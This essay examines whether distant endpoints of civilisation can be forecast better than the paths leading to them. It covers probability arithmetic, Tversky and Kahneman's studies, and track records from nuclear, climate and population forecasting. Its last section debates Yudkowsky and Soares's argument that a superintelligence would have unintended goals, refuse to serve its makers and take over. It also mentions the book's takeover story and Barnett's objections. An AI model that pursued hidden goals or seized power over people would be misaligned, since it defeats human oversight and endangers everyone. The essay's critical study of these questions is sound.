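If a path has a 3% chance of happening, its endpoint is at least 3% likely, but the true figure could be 3% or 97%. If we know only that a path breaks no laws of physics, we know that its endpoint is physically possible but almost nothing about how likely it is.

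It doesn't help much to say that we can't think of any other way things could go. Suppose we start with a 50% credence that some likely path leads away from the predicted endpoint, and then look for one without success. If a search like ours would find such a path only 20% of the time, the probability that it exists falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 1}\approx 44\%.$$

If the search would find it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. So an unsuccessful search is good evidence only when we have reason to think it would have succeeded if there were something to find. Engineers looking for ways a bridge could collapse can study earlier collapses, but nobody can study earlier civilisations that reached technological maturity. Popper complained that historicists accuse others of lacking imagination but can't themselves imagine "a change in the conditions of change".

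A defender can sometimes avoid relying on imagination by dividing the possibilities so that none is left out. In Bostrom's argument about collapse, for example, each cycle either ends the pattern or doesn't. An overlooked fact could still affect how quickly the chance of ending the pattern shrinks, but we at least know that this is the premise to examine.

### Every step or any route

People who disagree about whether an endpoint is likely may agree about every individual part of the story and disagree about how the parts combine. Imagine a path with ten steps, each of which has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones have. The chance that civilisation completes the path is

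$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

Each step will probably succeed, but the path as a whole will probably fail. The path's chance of success is also sensitive to small errors in the estimate for each step. Over ten steps, it would be 0.60 if each step had a 0.95 chance of success, and 0.11 if each had a 0.8 chance.

Now imagine five independent routes to the same endpoint, each with only a 0.2 chance of success. Civilisation needs just one of them, so its chance of arriving is

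$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

Any particular route will probably fail, yet the endpoint is likely.

But perhaps all five routes depend on one step that the forecaster never noticed, such as avoiding a major war, and this step has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. The true probability is then half as large, or about 0.34. Discovering more routes of the same kind can't raise it above 0.5, however many there are. (If the forecaster's figure of 0.2 for each route had already allowed for the shared step, the answer would be 0.46. That is still well below 0.67, because routes that share a step tend to fail together.)

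Critics can misuse the ten-step calculation. It works only if each 0.9 is the chance of success *given* that the earlier steps succeeded. If 0.9 is the chance of each step on its own, the chance of completing all ten could be anything from 0, if every attempt fails at exactly one step, to 0.9, if the same circumstances decide all of them. A group that has managed nine difficult steps is probably competent and well funded, so it has a better chance than most of managing the tenth. A critic can make almost any outcome look extremely unlikely by dividing the path into enough steps and adding a little doubt to each, especially if they forget that people may find a way round a step that fails.

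Several arguments about endpoints differ in whether they need every step to succeed or only one of many possible routes. Bostrom's case against a plateau relies largely on there being many routes, since something would have to block all of them for a plateau to occur. The lock-in argument depends largely on a series of steps, because a dominant institution has to succeed at every one and keep succeeding for millions of years.

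Many different disasters could threaten humanity, but each would cause extinction only if a long chain of events went wrong for us. People tend to think extinction likely if they count the disasters, and unlikely if they count the steps in one chain. The chains share a step, because every disaster would have to reach the people who are hardest to reach. One very secure refuge would therefore reduce the risk from many disasters at once.

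*A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related problem using Karnofsky's distinction between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". In sequence thinking, we make a best guess at each question in a single model and accept whatever follows, so one bad guess can ruin the conclusion. In cluster thinking, we weigh the conclusions of several perspectives against each other. A comparison between reducing existential risk and giving to the charities GiveWell recommends, for example, depends on the number of future lives, which nobody knows. The charities save about 0.025 lives per $100. If we expect $10^{24}$ future lives, spending the $100 to reduce existential risk by only $2.5\times10^{-26}$ would do as much good. If we expect $10^{14}$, another figure Greaves and MacAskill consider, the reduction has to be ten billion times larger.

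Cluster thinking gives some protection against this, as long as the perspectives are independent. But three arguments that civilisation will reach technological maturity may all depend on research continuing, in which case a permanent halt to research would undermine all three.

### Detail and probability

Describing the path in as much detail as possible can mislead forecasters, because a detailed path can feel more likely than its own endpoint. It can't be more likely, since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

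In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported two experiments on this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. That July they gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group saw only the outcome, and another saw the outcome together with a possible cause.

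| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

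The averages are geometric means. In each case people gave a higher probability to the narrower event. The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate that both will happen.

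These two experiments don't show which estimates were wrong. Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the forecasters who weren't told about Poland failed to think of it, and their estimate was too low. The same paper contains better evidence that detail can mislead. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack *and* was over 55. Although the students could compare the two statements directly, 58% chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% of another group made the mistake. A plausible causal link seems to be much of the reason people find the longer story attractive.

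Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* recommends justifying every detail in a forecast. For example, if a forecast involves China and an arms race, we should ask how anyone knows it will be China.

But leaving out detail causes errors too. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, found that people usually judge a possibility more likely when someone "unpacks" it into specific cases, and less likely when someone unpacks the alternatives.

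Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two other conditions. These three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but together they got 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one, although both groups had the same description of the patient.

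In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living for more than ten years. One of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to about 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

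The physicians might simply have overestimated whatever anyone asked them about. To check this, Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students for the chance that the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, or else for the chance that he would die there. The two averages came to 99%. So people seem to overestimate a possibility when someone spells it out and lumps the alternatives together. (The effect has limits, since other psychologists have found that an estimate can fall if all the cases on the list are unlikely ones.)

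Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which is also good advice for forecasters. If someone describes the rise of a permanent world government step by step and calls everything else "some other outcome", we will probably overestimate the chance of the government. If a critic lists twenty obstacles without considering how people might get round them, we will probably underestimate that chance.

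### What we gain from describing a path

Even an unlikely path can reveal steps that are easy to miss when considering only the endpoint. For example, anyone who tries to describe how one institution comes to dominate the world has to ask what its rivals would be doing in the meantime.

A path also gives us something to check before the end, which is why critics of arguments about superintelligence often ask for intermediate predictions. If a path has ten steps with a 0.9 chance each, and the first five succeed, the chance of completing it rises from 35% to 59%. A failed step rules out that path, but not necessarily the endpoint. If civilisation has five independent routes with a 0.2 chance each, losing one only lowers the chance of reaching the endpoint from 67% to 59%. But if a step that all the routes share fails for good, the chance falls to zero. The shared steps are therefore the ones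 to watch, and the forecaster should name them in advance. Otherwise, the forecaster can respond to every failure by saying that some other route is still open.

Early successes can still mislead us about the endpoint, because paths to very different endpoints may begin the same way. Extinction and technological maturity might both follow a century of rapid research. If someone thinks maturity is twice as likely as extinction and expects the same research to precede either, seeing that research succeed should not change those odds.

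## The record of long-range forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast of civilisation's endpoint. But many forecasts were made decades ahead for dates that have now passed, and they give some evidence about whether later states are harder to predict than earlier ones.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

One of the few careful tests of how well experts forecast 25 years ahead began in 1988. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each group judged 21 countries. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change a country's borders. Fifteen of the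 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in borders and secession.

The researchers chose things that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a fair chance of being right. They left out easy cases such as Iceland, which nobody expected to develop nuclear weapons.

They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

$$(f-x)^2,$$

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the average scores with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other gives every case the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

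| Question | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Specialists | Others | "No change" rule | True-frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
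| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors grew with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast on borders. But the simple rules also did worse over longer periods, because more had changed. Nuclear specialists did no better than the "no change" rule at 5 years, though this comparison is weak because it includes only one event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. At 10 and 25 years, they had less than half the rule's error. So their forecasts became less accurate at longer range but more useful compared with assuming no change. On borders, the forecasters did only slightly better than the true-frequency rule at 25 years.

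Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries acquiring them in the cases where that happened and 9% in the cases where it didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. For border changes that happened, specialists gave 37% and non-specialists gave 41%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the steps needed to build a bomb follow from well-understood science, while political scientists have no comparable account of what makes borders change. They think a handful of questions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, military strikes or aid could make it give up. One forecaster wrote in 1997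 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

If this explanation is right, the specialists did well because they knew which steps led to a bomb and how far along each country was. Their success would then support path-based reasoning over a few decades, at least where the steps are well understood, but it would provide little evidence about forecasts that ignore the path.

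The evidence is thin, though. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute. Their scale had no options between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Sceptics could also say that the questions were easy and the period was calm. However, the specialists' advantage remained when counting only the three countries that tested weapons, so it didn't come only from ruling out countries like Sweden.

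A harder problem is that history happens only once. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would have been

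$$0.95^{25} \approx 28\%.$$

We can't tell from a quarter-century without a catastrophe whether the low estimates were right. The problem is worse for human extinction, because forecasters can only examine a record in which it hasn't happened.

The study also extrapolates its error curves, which are based on only three time horizons. Forecasts about borders would become no better than always saying 50% soon after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that rule after a century. Always saying 50% is a weak standard, since the "no change" rule beat it easily at 25 years.

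### Why older forecasts teach so little

There are thousands of older forecasts, but most are hard to learn from. Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (2019), looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He also commissioned a new study. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

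Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Another from the same year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

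Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One 1977 forecast, which Muehlhauser counts as precise, was that cars in the United States would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars averaged about 28.5 that year, but all cars on the road averaged only about 22, so whether the forecast was right depends on which cars it covered. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, researchers had to decide what counts as a city and then estimate the total from figures for other years.

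Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was badly overconfident if they were 90% sure of each one, but about right if they were 50% sure.

Most exercises also lack a baseline, so we can't tell whether their forecasts were difficult. In 1980, for example, forecasters predicted that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high. Extending the growth rate of the early 1970s, a little under 2% a year, would have given about 6.6 billion, which is 8% too high. The forecast was more accurate than this baseline, but less impressive than its 4% error alone would suggest.

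The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people who produced the best-known long-range studies nor those who paid for them ever checked whether the forecasts came true.

These faults make the old forecasts poor evidence of whether long-range forecasts are usually right or wrong. Endpoint claims have most of the same faults, and usually lack a date as well.

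### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time. Climate is the long-run pattern of weather, including averages and how often extremes occur, usually taken over about 30 years. In January, we can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt causes the seasons regardless of the storms in between.

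Weather forecasters have to follow the atmosphere's path from its present state, and small errors in measuring that state grow. Better measurements and models have helped a good deal. According to the American Economic Association, five-day forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, though this is a gain of only four days in several decades.

Climate scientists don't need to know the weather in between. They calculate how much extra heat greenhouse gases trap and how far the planet has to warm before it loses as much heat to space as it receives. A simple model shows why this can make a later state easier to predict. Suppose that the world warms by 0.02°C a year, and that each year's temperature also varies at random around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1°C. The chance that a future year will be warmer than this one is then

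| Years ahead | Chance of being warmer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 30 | more than 99.99% |

A forecast that next year will be warmer than this one is little better than a coin toss, while the same forecast for 30 years ahead is nearly certain. The long-range forecast is reliable only because it predicts just the direction of change and the warming continues. Predicting *how much* warmer the world will be also requires knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

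In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures observed between each projection's publication and 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

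A projection can fail this test even if its physics is right. As RealClimate (2019) explains, some old models assumed that the air would contain 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, when the true figure was about 414. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating, which climate scientists call forcing:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

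Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing caused by people, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade because it assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre. If forcing rose by only 0.4 and the world warmed by 0.2°C, the prediction was 50% too high. But the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics was right.

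On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Hansen's 1988 projections show how the two tests differ. He used three emissions scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It predicted too much warming up to 2017, but passed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for its overly strong forcing. (By RealClimate's 2026 update, the gap had narrowed, with observed temperatures just a little below Scenario B.) Hansen's lowest scenario failed even the corrected test because its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, and the correction becomes unreliable when the assumed path is so different from the real one.

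Some of these passes came from flawed models. Several projections from the 1970s left out the time the deep ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors partly cancelled, so their temperatures came out about right. One of them, by Mitchell, passed the first test and failed the second. A wide confidence interval also makes it easier to pass, so a projection can be rated consistent without being precise.

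Newer climate models aren't always better. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the most recent full generation of models has, on average, simulated warming about 25% faster than observed over the past 55 years. The excess comes from a subset of very sensitive models.

Still, this is good evidence that people can predict an outcome decades ahead if someone gives them the relevant facts about the path. To turn such conditional predictions into a forecast, we have to weigh each path by its probability:

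$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i P(\text{path}_i)\,P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{path}_i).$$

Physics supplies only the last term. That term was so useful because it required only a very short summary of the path. People could estimate the warming from the change in total forcing, without knowing which countries burned the coal or why. An endpoint argument could work the same way if we knew which few facts about the coming centuries mattered, but nobody has identified those facts for most questions about civilisation.

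### Flight, population and the end of history

Some famous predictions were much closer to endpoint claims, and they did better or worse depending on what they were about.

Some of the most successful long-range forecasts have been claims that something is physically possible. The engineer George Cayley argued in 1809 that a fixed wing could carry a person if an engine supplied enough power. He was right, although no engine of the time was light enough. Birds were already proof that something heavier than air could fly. Tsiolkovsky's calculations about rockets were right for similar reasons.

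Dates were harder to predict, even for someone about to solve the problem. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. About ten weeks before they did, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Tsiolkovsky also went beyond his calculations and predicted that people would spread throughout the solar system, which hasn't happened yet.

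Claims of impossibility have a worse reputation than claims of possibility. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one person through the air at will would require a new metal or a new force, but it required neither. His argument covered only the materials and designs he knew, whereas the argument against perpetual motion machines, which still stands, applies to any material or design.

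Predictions that something will level off have a mixed record. In an extreme case, according to Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories*, Aristotle assumed that people had already discovered everything there was to discover, so the future would look like the past. He was wrong, but his inference was reasonable because material conditions hardly changed in his lifetime.

In 1936 the biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Sophia Gould fitted an S-shaped curve to past world population figures and concluded that population would level off at about 2.6 billion by around 2100. The actual population passed that level in the early 1950s. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was about 3% too high.

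Pearl and Gould had the harder task, because early data say very little about where an S-shaped curve will stop. The usual formula for such a curve is

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where *K* is the final level and $t_0$ is the year in which the curve reaches half of it. Long before then, the curve is almost the same as simple exponential growth:

$$N(t) \approx K e^{-rt_0}\,e^{rt}.$$

Doubling *K* and moving $t_0$ later by $(\ln 2)/r$ years leaves this expression unchanged. With growth of 2% a year, the same early figures therefore fit one ceiling almost as well as a ceiling twice as high that the population approaches 35 years later. The United Nations had to project births and deaths for only 42 years, starting with people whose ages it roughly knew, so it didn't have to find the ceiling.

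Pearl and Gould may still turn out to be right that world population will level off. Their curve was a much better guide to the shape of population growth than to the size it would reach. The growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, and in 2024 the United Nations projected a peak population of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Forecasts that society is destined to reach a particular end state have done worst. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels called the fall of the capitalist class and the victory of the workers equally inevitable. They were right that capitalism would spread across the world and keep upsetting older ways of life. But workers in the industrial countries generally grew richer, and revolutionaries inspired by Marx won power in Russia and China, which were mostly agricultural. The states they founded didn't wither away into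 classless societies, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A Marxist can reply that the revolution is only late. Nobody can prove this reply wrong, because the forecast has no deadline, but the reply gives us no reason to expect the revolution.

Marx described a path to revolution at length, but trade unions, wider voting rights and welfare states changed the conditions that were supposed to lead to it. His example shows that a detailed path doesn't guarantee a good forecast, especially when the forecaster is wrong about how people will respond to events along the way.

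Francis Fukuyama argued in his 1989 essay *The End of History?* that Western liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He thought liberalism had won mainly in the world of ideas, and he didn't mean that wars and elections would stop. Over the next decade, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and many countries became democracies, which seemed to support him. Since then, China has grown rich without becoming a democracy, and Freedom House, which rates political freedom, has reported a global decline that began in 2006. A few decades of evidence for and against a claim about the very long run don't settle it.

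Fukuyama himself raised a more basic problem in 1999, when he wrote that history could not end as long as science continued, because biotechnology might change human nature, on which his argument depended. This is close to Popper's objection about the growth of knowledge. The social claims are less secure than Cayley's or Tsiolkovsky's because new discoveries can change what people want and what governments can do, while the laws that govern wings and rockets stay the same.

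In the 1997 part of the Tetlock study, forecasters who thought power politics was becoming irrelevant were *more* worried about nuclear war over the next century than those who expected power politics to continue, which the researchers hadn't expected. The sample was only 34 people, so the result may mean little, but it does show that forecasters can agree about a broad historical trend without drawing the obvious conclusion from it.

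Patterns in a list like this may mislead, because the predictions people remember are not a representative sample. Suppose that 1,000 writers each make one bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 will be right, and someone could cite only those to argue that writers foresee the future well, or cite only the other 950 to argue that they don't. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting select examples in this way, with optimists listing hits and sceptics listing misses. Masrani complains that some longtermists do both, citing climate forecasts to show what science can do, and the failures of *The Population Bomb* and *Limits to Growth* to show that planning ahead has a terrible record.

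The comparison of flight, population and communism has the same weakness. These examples are not a random sample, and a list of physical possibilities could easily include schemes that never worked. A fair test would collect every prediction from a set of sources, including the boring ones, before anyone checked the results. The reasons for expecting physical claims to do better are stronger than the evidence from these few cases.

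### Beyond a century

No record exists of how well people forecast civilisation over thousands of years. The Tetlock study covers 25 years, and even its forecasts of nuclear war extend only to 2097. Tarsney, in *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, says it is very hard to find accurate, non-trivial predictions made more than a century ahead, let alone millennia. He treats this as a reason for pessimism, but it partly reflects a lack of evidence, because few people in the past wrote down predictions that can now be scored.

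Newer projects will add evidence only slowly. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a tournament in which 169 forecasters, including subject experts and people with excellent records on short-range forecasts, estimated risks to humanity over the next century. The longest of those forecasts can't be scored for decades.

David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examine long-range forecasting in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a reader's response, takes the chapter as a warning that data become less relevant as they age and that unprecedented events cannot be predicted. The response is more hopeful about machine learning combined with local knowledge, but its examples come from solar power projects in Nigeria, where small errors about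 subsidies or public support could badly distort a forecast only a decade ahead.

Another approach is to measure how quickly uncertainty grows over short periods and extend the trend. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* does this with randomised trials of development programmes, which provide data for horizons of 1 to 20 years. The idea is that we start out expecting an action to have little long-run effect, and that a noisier forecast should change our minds less. On the report's preferred, best-case estimates, we should expect only 10% of the forecast effect after 561 years, and 1% after 6,168. These figures closely fit the formula

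$$w(t) = \frac{1}{1+t/62},$$

where *w* is the fraction of the forecast effect that we should still expect after *t* years. The formula follows if the variance of the forecast's error grows in proportion to time.

Rethink Priorities calls these estimates highly uncertain, and 6,168 years is about 300 times longer than the longest period in the data. The result also depends on uncertainty continuing to grow in the same way. Someone who expects civilisation to enter a permanent state within a few centuries would reject that assumption, because much of the uncertainty about an action's effects would stop growing after that. Twenty years of data from development programmes can't show which view is right.

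## The dispute over predicting the outcome of superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. People may not have to wait thousands of years to find out whether this argument about civilisation's endpoint is right. Like Vinge in 1983, Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of the outcome than of the events leading to it. But their claim still partly depends on the path, since it applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence in roughly the present way.

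### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". They think good forecasters look for questions about the future that become easy when seen from the right angle. How a superintelligence would fight humanity is a hard call, in their view, but it is an easy call that it would win. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, lists its other easy calls. Among them are that artificial minds will exceed human ones, that a superintelligence won't dutifully serve its makers, and that it will repurpose the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. (Even easy calls can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972.)

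The book also tells a story in which an AI system takes over and kills everyone. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* explains that the story isn't a prediction, because a few choices that each seem plausible are enough to make the whole story very unlikely. At several points Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives, to illustrate that the story ends badly whichever way it goes. These alternatives illustrate convergence well, but they aren't evidence of it, because the same two people chose them all.

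They support the idea of easy calls with three comparisons, and the outcome is predictable for a different reason in each.

**The lottery ticket.** Nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, there are

$$\binom{49}{6} = 13{,}983{,}816$$

possible tickets. We can turn this count into a probability because the machine makes every combination equally likely and the draw has nothing to do with how you chose.

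The book argues in a similar way about what AI systems will want. Engineers build an AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well. They don't write its goals, and nobody knows what it has come to want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the human taste for ice cream. Aliens who studied our ancestors millions of years ago would have struggled to predict that we would prefer it to every food those ancestors could get. If an AI system could end up wanting any of a vast number of things, and very few of them involve keeping people alive, its goals will probably be bad for us.

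Training, however, doesn't pick goals at random, and a non-random process can find a rare option. In *counting arguments and ai*, segyges criticises a different argument using the example of a phone's autocorrect, which can't check every possible correction at each keypress and doesn't need to. Suppose only one goal in a billion is safe for humans, but training makes each safe goal ten billion times as likely as each unsafe one. The chance of a safe goal is then about 91%. Counting safe and unsafe goals is therefore useless without some idea of how strongly training favours the goals that developers intend.

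The ice cream example is some evidence about this, because natural selection produced a taste that doesn't match what it selected for. The mismatch is only partial, though, since ice cream is full of the sugar and fat that our ancestors needed. Developers can also test a system and retrain it if they dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system powerful enough to do so. This is a serious worry, but it is a claim about engineering that could be true for some training methods and false for others.

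An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Melting 20 grams of ice takes about 6,700 joules, and 250 grams of water at 80°C gives up that much heat by cooling about six degrees. Almost every possible arrangement of the molecules leads to the same result. People have also watched many ice cubes melt, so both physics and experience support the prediction.

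Nobody has found a comparable law about the goals of trained AI systems, and nobody has observed even one superintelligence. Quirk likes the passage but thinks it hints at a "natural law" level of confidence. Some outcomes are nearly certain even when the details aren't, but showing that AI is such a case requires a separate argument.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on the book's website, uses the example of a match against Stockfish 17. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will win.

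It is easy because Stockfish has a known goal in a game with fixed rules, and a long record of results. Chess ratings turn that record into forecasts. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should average

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a gap of 800 points, that is 0.99. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

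The website concludes that, in general, the smarter an AI system is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it is steering towards. This is plausible for a system that steers consistently towards something, but it doesn't help us predict what that destination will be. We know Stockfish's goal because programmers gave it the goal of winning at chess, but people disagree about what goals a future superintelligence would have.

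So the case for extinction needs the lottery argument to supply the goal and the chess argument to supply the victory. Someone who is 95% sure that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, but only 50% sure that it would have goals that led it to, should put this route to extinction at about 48%. Quirk is in roughly this position. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and remarks that it would have many routes to victory and need only one. He is less persuaded that it would use that power, or that it would refuse to serve its creators. (He also thinks that nobody should build one whether the probability of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%.)

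### Barnett's objection

The dispute predates the book. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett responded to a statement of MIRI's strategy. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while his own figure was below 20%. He complained that MIRI had made hardly any distinctive predictions about what would happen before the disaster, which made its theory look impossible to falsify. Yudkowsky answered such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, arguing that it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting and that Yudkowsky had given no good reason for the reversal.

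Barnett accepted that the pattern sometimes reverses. Chemists, for example, can often predict the stable products of a reaction when they can hardly observe the states in between, because theory and experiment both give them strong reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable reason to expect that the world after advanced AI would settle into one particular state almost regardless of how people developed the technology. Even if it did, someone would still have to show that everyone is dead in that state.

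He also thought the chess comparison hid its assumptions, and asked several questions about it:

- Why should creating an advanced AI system start a zero-sum game, in which anything one side gains the other loses?
- Why would there be just two sides? All the humans might not act together, and neither might all the AI systems.
- Does the AI system want to win, or want anything at all?
- What counts as winning? Ending up with more resources than humanity is very different from killing everyone.

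The last of these matters most. Chess has no partial wins, but a rich country can be far more powerful than a poor one without destroying it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system that cared nothing for people would have no reason to leave them the resources they need to live. That reply is reasonable if its premise is true, so it depends on the argument about goals. If there are many AI systems with different goals, the outcome could also depend on whether they fight, trade or make treaties, which the chess comparison doesn't help predict.

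Chess players also start with equal armies. A competent amateur with a full set of pieces could beat Stockfish if the engine had only a king and pawns. Humans would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, so a superintelligence's greater intelligence might not be enough. But both chess players know the rules, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that people didn't realise was possible, and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. This weakens the objection, though how much depends on what AI systems control by then, and people keep handing over more control.

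### What a true theory should predict on the way

Some people who replied to Barnett cited the example of weather and climate. He answered that this compares a single day with an average, and that the proper comparison is between the climate in 2040 and the climate in 2100, of which 2040 is easier to predict. Another participant gave a better example. If scientists project that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050, we can be over 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still be there in 2040. As with the radioactive atom, almost all the likely dates fall before the later year. A forecaster still needs climate science to estimate those dates.

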